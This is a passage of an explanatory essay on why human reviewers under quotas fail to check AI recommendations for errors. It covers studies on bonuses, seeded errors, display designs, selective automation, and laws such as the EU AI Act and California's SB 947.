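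Agarwal and colleagues' participants were members of the public, so they had no professional identity at stake. Earlier work in radiology had given a different explanation, that people undervalued the AI's information. It is therefore unclear whether experts reject good advice mainly because they are overconfident or because they undervalue the AI.

Self-confidence may still help, since it was associated with more critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey, and critical thinking should help people find errors. If an office raised Joan's confidence, she would override more suggestions, but the office would need to know how often her overrides were right before calling this an improvement.

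### Workers who don't want to be seen following AI

People may also reject advice because they want to protect their reputation. Almog hired 450 freelancers through the website Upwork to sort images. Workers gave their own answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They earned $10, and 30 percent would be offered the job again at double the pay, based on an evaluator's opinion of their work.

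Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer. This made the second group switch less often, in 26.2 percent of cases compared with 30.5 percent. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, so they lost about five correct answers for every eight switches they avoided.

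The workers whose switching was visible spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at choosing when to follow the AI. They did override the AI more often, and a manager who saw only that might have mistaken it for more careful checking.

Almog told everybody that the evaluator would judge workers by how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI help. Workers therefore had little reason to hide their use of AI, but they still hid it. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good record on Upwork made no difference.

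To find out what workers feared, Almog let them choose a trait to highlight in public feedback on their profiles. When the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. Their concern had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, the raters marked a colleague down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for getting one answer wrong.

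A good impression could lead to more work at higher pay, so this isn't purely a matter of pride. But Almog reports that in a companion experiment, people followed the AI less to protect their image even when nobody's opinion affected their pay, which lowered their chance of a bonus.

Visibility seems to have the opposite effect in offices where staff fear blame for overriding. The effect probably depends on which choice the worker expects to look bad. If colleagues started calling Joan a rubber stamp, she might override more but, like Almog's workers, not make better decisions.

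### Whether quotas wear investment down

A quota could gradually make Joan care less. If she has to approve files unread every day, she can keep feeling bad about it or decide that checking is somebody else's job. Under Akerlof and Kranton's model, a caseworker who starts to see herself as an outsider would need stronger rewards to do work she once did out of pride.

The closest evidence comes from research on rewards. In 1999 the psychologists Deci, Koestner and Ryan reviewed 128 experiments and found that people who had earned a reward for doing or finishing an interesting task later did less of it by choice. They found no such effect for dull tasks, and Joan may find much of her reading dull. Most of the experiments were also short, while a quota can last for years.

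Workers can become less invested in a role even without much pressure for volume. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors were required to comment on only five conversations a week, but they found the work repetitive, missed contact with the students and couldn't see whether their comments made any difference.

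The researchers then changed the software to let tutors filter conversations and share examples with one another. The filter made the work more stimulating, and the tutors valued contact with colleagues, but they still doubted that their comments mattered. Joan could have the same doubt if she never hears what happens to claimants after she corrects a recommendation. The study had only eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how much such doubts reduce checking.

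Time pressure can also change which cases a motivated person looks at. In the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran, small groups had 20 minutes to review an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many participants tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for points the AI had awarded wrongly, making sure borderline answers got a fair mark, or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark. Concentrating on enjoyable tests would keep a reviewer interested but could miss errors in the tedious answers.

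Workers paid by volume can stay somewhat invested in their role, at least for a single session. The Indian loan officers, for example, still turned down some applications even though they would have earned money by approving them.

An office's average level of investment could also fall without any worker becoming less invested. Just as Safelite's pay per job attracted faster workers, a high quota might drive out the people who mind closing files unread.

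A quota may make caseworkers care less about their work, or it may only leave them too little time to check suggestions. To find out which, an office could lower the target for some teams and add deliberate errors to their queues. Caseworkers who still care should start reading files again once they have time. If they don't, they may have stopped caring, or accepting without reading may have become a habit. Asking them about their work before and after the change would help distinguish these two explanations.

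## Measures that make checking worth the effort

Lowering Joan's target would give her time to read files, but an office with a long queue of claimants may not want her to decide fewer cases a day. Most measures that researchers and lawmakers have proposed keep the target the same. They involve paying people for checking, changing what appears on the screen, taking some cases away from people altogether, or requiring human review by law.

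### Bonuses for independent work

Under the acceptance rule, Joan sometimes accepts an answer she could improve on, because solving the case takes effort and accepting takes almost none. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus, θ, which she earns only if she solves the case herself and gets it right. She then accepts the software's answer when:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/s

The bonus θ exactly offsets Joan's effort when it equals λ/P_H, the effort of solving a case divided by her chance of being right. In the earlier example, she was right 90 percent of the time and solving a case took 1.5 points of effort, so the bonus should be about 1.7 points. She would then accept an answer only if the software was at least as likely to be right as she was. With a bonus of 3 points, she would solve every case herself even if the software never made a mistake.

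Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus on 180 people in the United States, split into three groups of 60. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. The screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence level. Participants could accept that answer or classify the image themselves on a second screen, which didn't show the AI's answer. The researchers picked ten images on which people usually do better than the AI, ten on which they do worse, and ten on which they do about equally well.

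The first group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for solving an image themselves only when the AI's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
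| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Correct where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus cut acceptance by three-quarters without improving accuracy. Many people chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer. This happened 45 percent of the time with the flat bonus, 32 percent with the targeted bonus and 17 percent with no bonus. Some of them had solved the image themselves, since anyone who does so correctly will agree with the AI whenever it is right. But participants also admitted to doing it for the money. One wrote that when the AI backed up their own view, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment." Joan could do the same by clicking "decide it myself" and typing in the recommendation.

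The targeted bonus raised accuracy most on the images where people outperform the AI, by about 7.5 percentage points, as Holstein and colleagues intended. The overall gain of one point is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size. Holstein and colleagues found the gain significant using a test that gives more weight to people who finished more images. The 7.5-point gain could also be due to chance, but the fall in acceptance is far too large for that.

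People with the targeted bonus also finished fewer images, partly because they found the task more mentally demanding. Multiplying the averages in the table gives roughly 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the flat bonus. A manager who counts correct decisions per day might therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though people copied answers to earn it.

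Either bonus requires somebody to know the right answer soon after the decision, but Joan's office may not find out for months. Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for the checking itself, if the employer can observe it. In their model, this leads more workers to check the AI's output and reduces the number who make worse decisions with AI than without it. An office that records who opens each file could try this immediately. But Joan could open a file and leave it on the screen while she closed another case, much as staff in China met their quota of AI queries by repeating old ones.

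A bonus also doesn't give workers more time to check. If Joan's target takes up her whole day, she will check only if the bonus is worth more to her than meeting the target.

### Paying people to catch seeded errors

An employer who plants errors in the queue knows the right answers in advance and can pay for them the same day. Yin and colleagues propose that the software should deliberately show a wrong answer in a random share of cases, ρ, and that the worker should earn a bonus, b, for each of these seeded errors she corrects. If effort, e, works as it did in their earlier example, her expected gain from each case is:

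ρ × b × e − ½e²

By the same reasoning as before, she chooses:

e = ρ × b

Unlike the earlier formula, e = p × R, this one doesn't include the software's own error rate. Suppose the employer seeds errors into 5 percent of cases and pays a bonus of 10 points for each one caught. The worker chooses an effort of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and catches half of all errors, seeded or genuine. The employer expects to pay 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 points per case. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time, getting the same effort by rewarding correct answers would cost almost 50 points per case.

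The table shows what the scheme achieves over 1,000 cases, 50 of them seeded. It leaves out basic pay and the work of preparing the seeded cases.

| Share of the software's own answers that are wrong | Bonuses paid | Genuine errors caught | Bonuses per genuine error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 24 | 11 |
| 1% | 250 | 4.8 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 0.5 | 526 |

The employer can now keep the worker attentive for the same amount however good the software gets, but she catches fewer genuine errors as it improves. If a correct decision is worth 200 points to a claimant, as in the earlier example, the scheme is worth paying for when the software's error rate is 1 percent but not when it is 0.1 percent.

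The employer could also seed errors into 1 percent of cases and pay 50 points for each one corrected. In the model, this produces the same effort for the same money, and the worker spends less time on test cases. But Joan, who makes twenty decisions a day, would meet a seeded error about once a week instead of once a day, and people who dislike risk value a large, rare bonus at less than its average payout.

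Seeding encourages workers to check ordinary cases only if they can't tell which cases are seeded. If Joan could recognise a seeded case, she would correct it, collect the bonus and accept everything else unread. If she can only guess, her effort on an ordinary case depends on how likely she thinks it is to be seeded. With a bonus of 10, she will choose an effort of 0.2 if she puts that chance at 2 percent.

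Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded cases hard to spot. The employer can alter a correct suggestion, which is easy to do in bulk, but a clumsy alteration may stand out. Or it can reuse real mistakes that the software made and somebody corrected. These are realistic, but the employer needs a stock of them. A benefits office would also have to change the dates and names, or Joan might notice that she was reading an old claim.

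The evidence for this scheme comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues compared it with other ways of collecting human labels for statistical estimates, and found that it reached the same precision for about 70 to 80 percent less money. It still did better when the simulated workers valued the bonus less than the employer had assumed. But the simulated workers chose their effort by a formula like the one above, so the simulations can't show whether real people would do the same.

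Employers already use seeded errors as tests. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, and companies that hire people online to label data often mix in questions with known answers. Seeding may also help without any bonus. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study caught more hidden mistakes after they had seen how their earlier solutions failed, although practice may explain part of that. An office that seeded errors into benefit claims would have to ensure that a seeded refusal Joan missed never reached a claimant.

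### A bonus that left accuracy unchanged

Paying people for accuracy helps only if trying harder would make them more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were true. Everyone could search the web, and some also saw an AI fact-checker's output. In the bonus groups, people who completed at least six judgements and got 80 percent right earned double the usual hourly pay.

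The researchers looked at the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Raters without AI help were right 67.3 percent of the time without a bonus and 68.9 percent with one. Raters who saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found were right 73.3 percent of the time without a bonus and 72.4 percent with one. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did no better with the bonus, and still made many more mistakes than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

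The bonus may have helped in one respect, since unaided raters improved from 61.4 to 67.1 percent on the sentences the AI had got wrong. But this result is barely statistically significant, and the researchers made many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

Raters seem to have taken longer when they could earn the bonus. If so, they tried harder but were no more accurate overall, as we would expect if skill or attention limited their accuracy. That supports the psychologists who doubt that people miss errors mainly to save effort.

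The bonus's all-or-nothing form may also be to blame. With average accuracy around 70 percent, many raters may have thought 80 percent was out of reach, while a rater confident of scoring 90 percent had no reason to take more care. The Indian loan officers' pay depended on every decision, and they became better at telling good loans from bad. An office that wants to pay for accuracy would probably do better to reward each correct decision than to set another target.

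### Changing what appears on the screen

A designer can prevent people from accepting a suggestion unread by hiding it until they have given their own answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with two other designs meant to interrupt quick reactions, including one that made people wait for the AI's advice. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

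Answering before seeing the recommendation also reduced overreliance in Swaroop and colleagues' later experiment, but participants faced no penalty for being slow. If Joan had to decide twenty claims a day herself first, at twenty minutes each, she would need 400 minutes, not counting any time spent on the recommendations. Under a strict quota, she might enter any answer to reveal the recommendation and then switch to it.

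Asking for the person's view first may also add little. Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that collects people's assessments and combines them with the AI's. They calculate that, once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, adding people's assessments this way would barely improve accuracy further. They also point out that people might exaggerate their views to get their way.

Another approach is to show people the evidence the software found but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested nine AI displays against unaided rating. Only one, which showed search results and selected quotations but no reasoning or verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. Raters who used it were correct 79 percent of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71 percent for unaided raters, and did no worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning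 and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

For Joan, such a display might open the doctor's letter at the relevant paragraph and leave the decision to her, so she would have no suggested answer to accept without checking. The office would save less time than it hoped to when it bought the software. In the study by Jain and colleagues, raters took longer with every form of AI help than without it.

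The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, many of the raters had done similar work before, and the quotations no longer improved accuracy. The fullest display, with the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the hardest sentences from 74 to 70 percent. A display that helped new staff in a test could therefore be useless or harmful a year later.

### Letting the software decide the confident cases

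If Joan is going to accept most recommendations unread, her office could let the software decide those cases and give her the rest. Under this arrangement, sometimes called selective automation, she spends her time on the cases where a check is most likely to change the answer.

On the team with shorter claims, deciding a case takes 6 minutes, a full check adds 9, and about 2.5 errors a day get through at a target of 60 cases. Suppose the software decides the 40 cases it is most confident about and gets 2 percent of them wrong. The other 20 must then contain most of the errors, at a rate of 11 percent. Joan can decide and fully check all 20 in five hours. She misses about 0.4 errors and the software makes 0.8, so about 1.2 wrong decisions go out a day. If her manager raised her target to 80 uncertain cases to fill the rest of her day, she would have no time for checks and would let through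 about nine errors.

Jain and colleagues tested dividing 1,918 sentences between an AI and human raters according to the AI's confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual raters 75.1 percent. When the AI decided every sentence on which its confidence was above 62 percent and people decided the other 280, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent. It reached 91.3 percent when those people could also see the AI's quotations, though some of them had practised in earlier rounds, which may account for part of the rise. The researchers used the majority verdict of several raters on each of the 280 sentences, so a single caseworker would probably add less.

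In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) planned a similar test, in which 2,000 people would judge eight claims under each of several arrangements. The researchers report that the best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate on those remaining claims made no detectable difference. A study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal and three other researchers, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), similarly found that unless radiologists could correct their mistakes in using the AI's information, it was best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

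If the software alone decides the cases it is confident about, nobody will catch its mistakes in them. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that their first arrangement left about 206 sentences wrong, about 125 of which the AI had decided alone. An office could have people check a random sample of the confident cases to learn how often the software gets them wrong, but this would correct few individual errors.

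The arrangement also depends on how well the software's confidence predicts its accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose their 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the result may be better than it would be on new sentences. A benefits office would have to set the threshold again whenever the rules, the software or the claimants changed.

Some people object to a machine deciding their claim however accurate it is, and European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also looked for the best design when people must make every decision. In that case, showing people the AI's estimate helped, and a three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability.

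Selective automation may harm claimants less than this objection suggests. If Joan is accepting high-confidence recommendations unread, the software already decides those claims, and her signature makes the decisions look like hers. An office could also let the software make awards but leave every refusal to a person. The office would make some wrong payments, but nobody would lose an income without a human decision.

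### Laws that require human review

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act counts systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so it would cover software like Joan's. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

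Neither article limits a reviewer's caseload or sets a minimum time for each case. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to read the file, and that oversight at 80 cases a day is not effective. But an office could give Joan a training course on automation bias and a clearly marked "override" button without changing her target.

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, said the law would be the first of its kind in the United States. It covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, so it would not help Joan's claimants. It could protect Joan if she worked in California and software recommended firing her for missing her target.

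According to the law's text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If it relies primarily on one, it must have a person corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other information such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds misleading. It must also tell the employee that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

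Under SB 947, a reviewer has to find support for the software's conclusion before the employer can act on it. On paper, this reverses the imbalance in the Home Office's tool, where staff must give a reason to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. Finding support may not take much work in practice, because a hurried reviewer can probably find something unfavourable in most personnel files. An employer could also argue that it didn't rely "primarily" on the software, although it would have to prove this in court.

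SB 947 doesn't limit the reviewer's workload either, so a manager who had to review 200 recommended dismissals in an afternoon could comply with much of the bill on paper without seriously considering any of them. The bill mentions quotas only in a section on overlapping notice rules, which it says doesn't apply to quotas. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, SB 7, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, did define a quota as a required speed or amount of work that an employee could suffer for failing to meet. That bill, too, concerned how employers treat their workers.

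### Whether required review makes bad systems look safe

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that laws like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that most people can't do what the policies expect of them. The requirement then gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will review its output and, when something goes wrong, blame that person instead of the officials who chose the system. New Zealand's ACC, for example, answered critics of its model by saying that people make its decisions, and doctors signed Cigna's refusals.

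A duty to have a person review automated decisions gives people a rule they can enforce. The families suing UnitedHealth have made the lack of human oversight central to their case. Without that duty, insurers could openly automate refusals, and patients would have one less ground for complaint. Review may also catch the most obvious mistakes, even when the reviewer is hurried.

Green would keep people involved in decisions but require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could examine the justification and the evidence before the system went into use. The agency could gather that evidence by testing reviewers with seeded errors at their normal workload. If Joan caught only a small share of the seeded errors at her usual target, her agency would have to lower the target, find a better way for her to check, or stop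 presenting her review as a safeguard.
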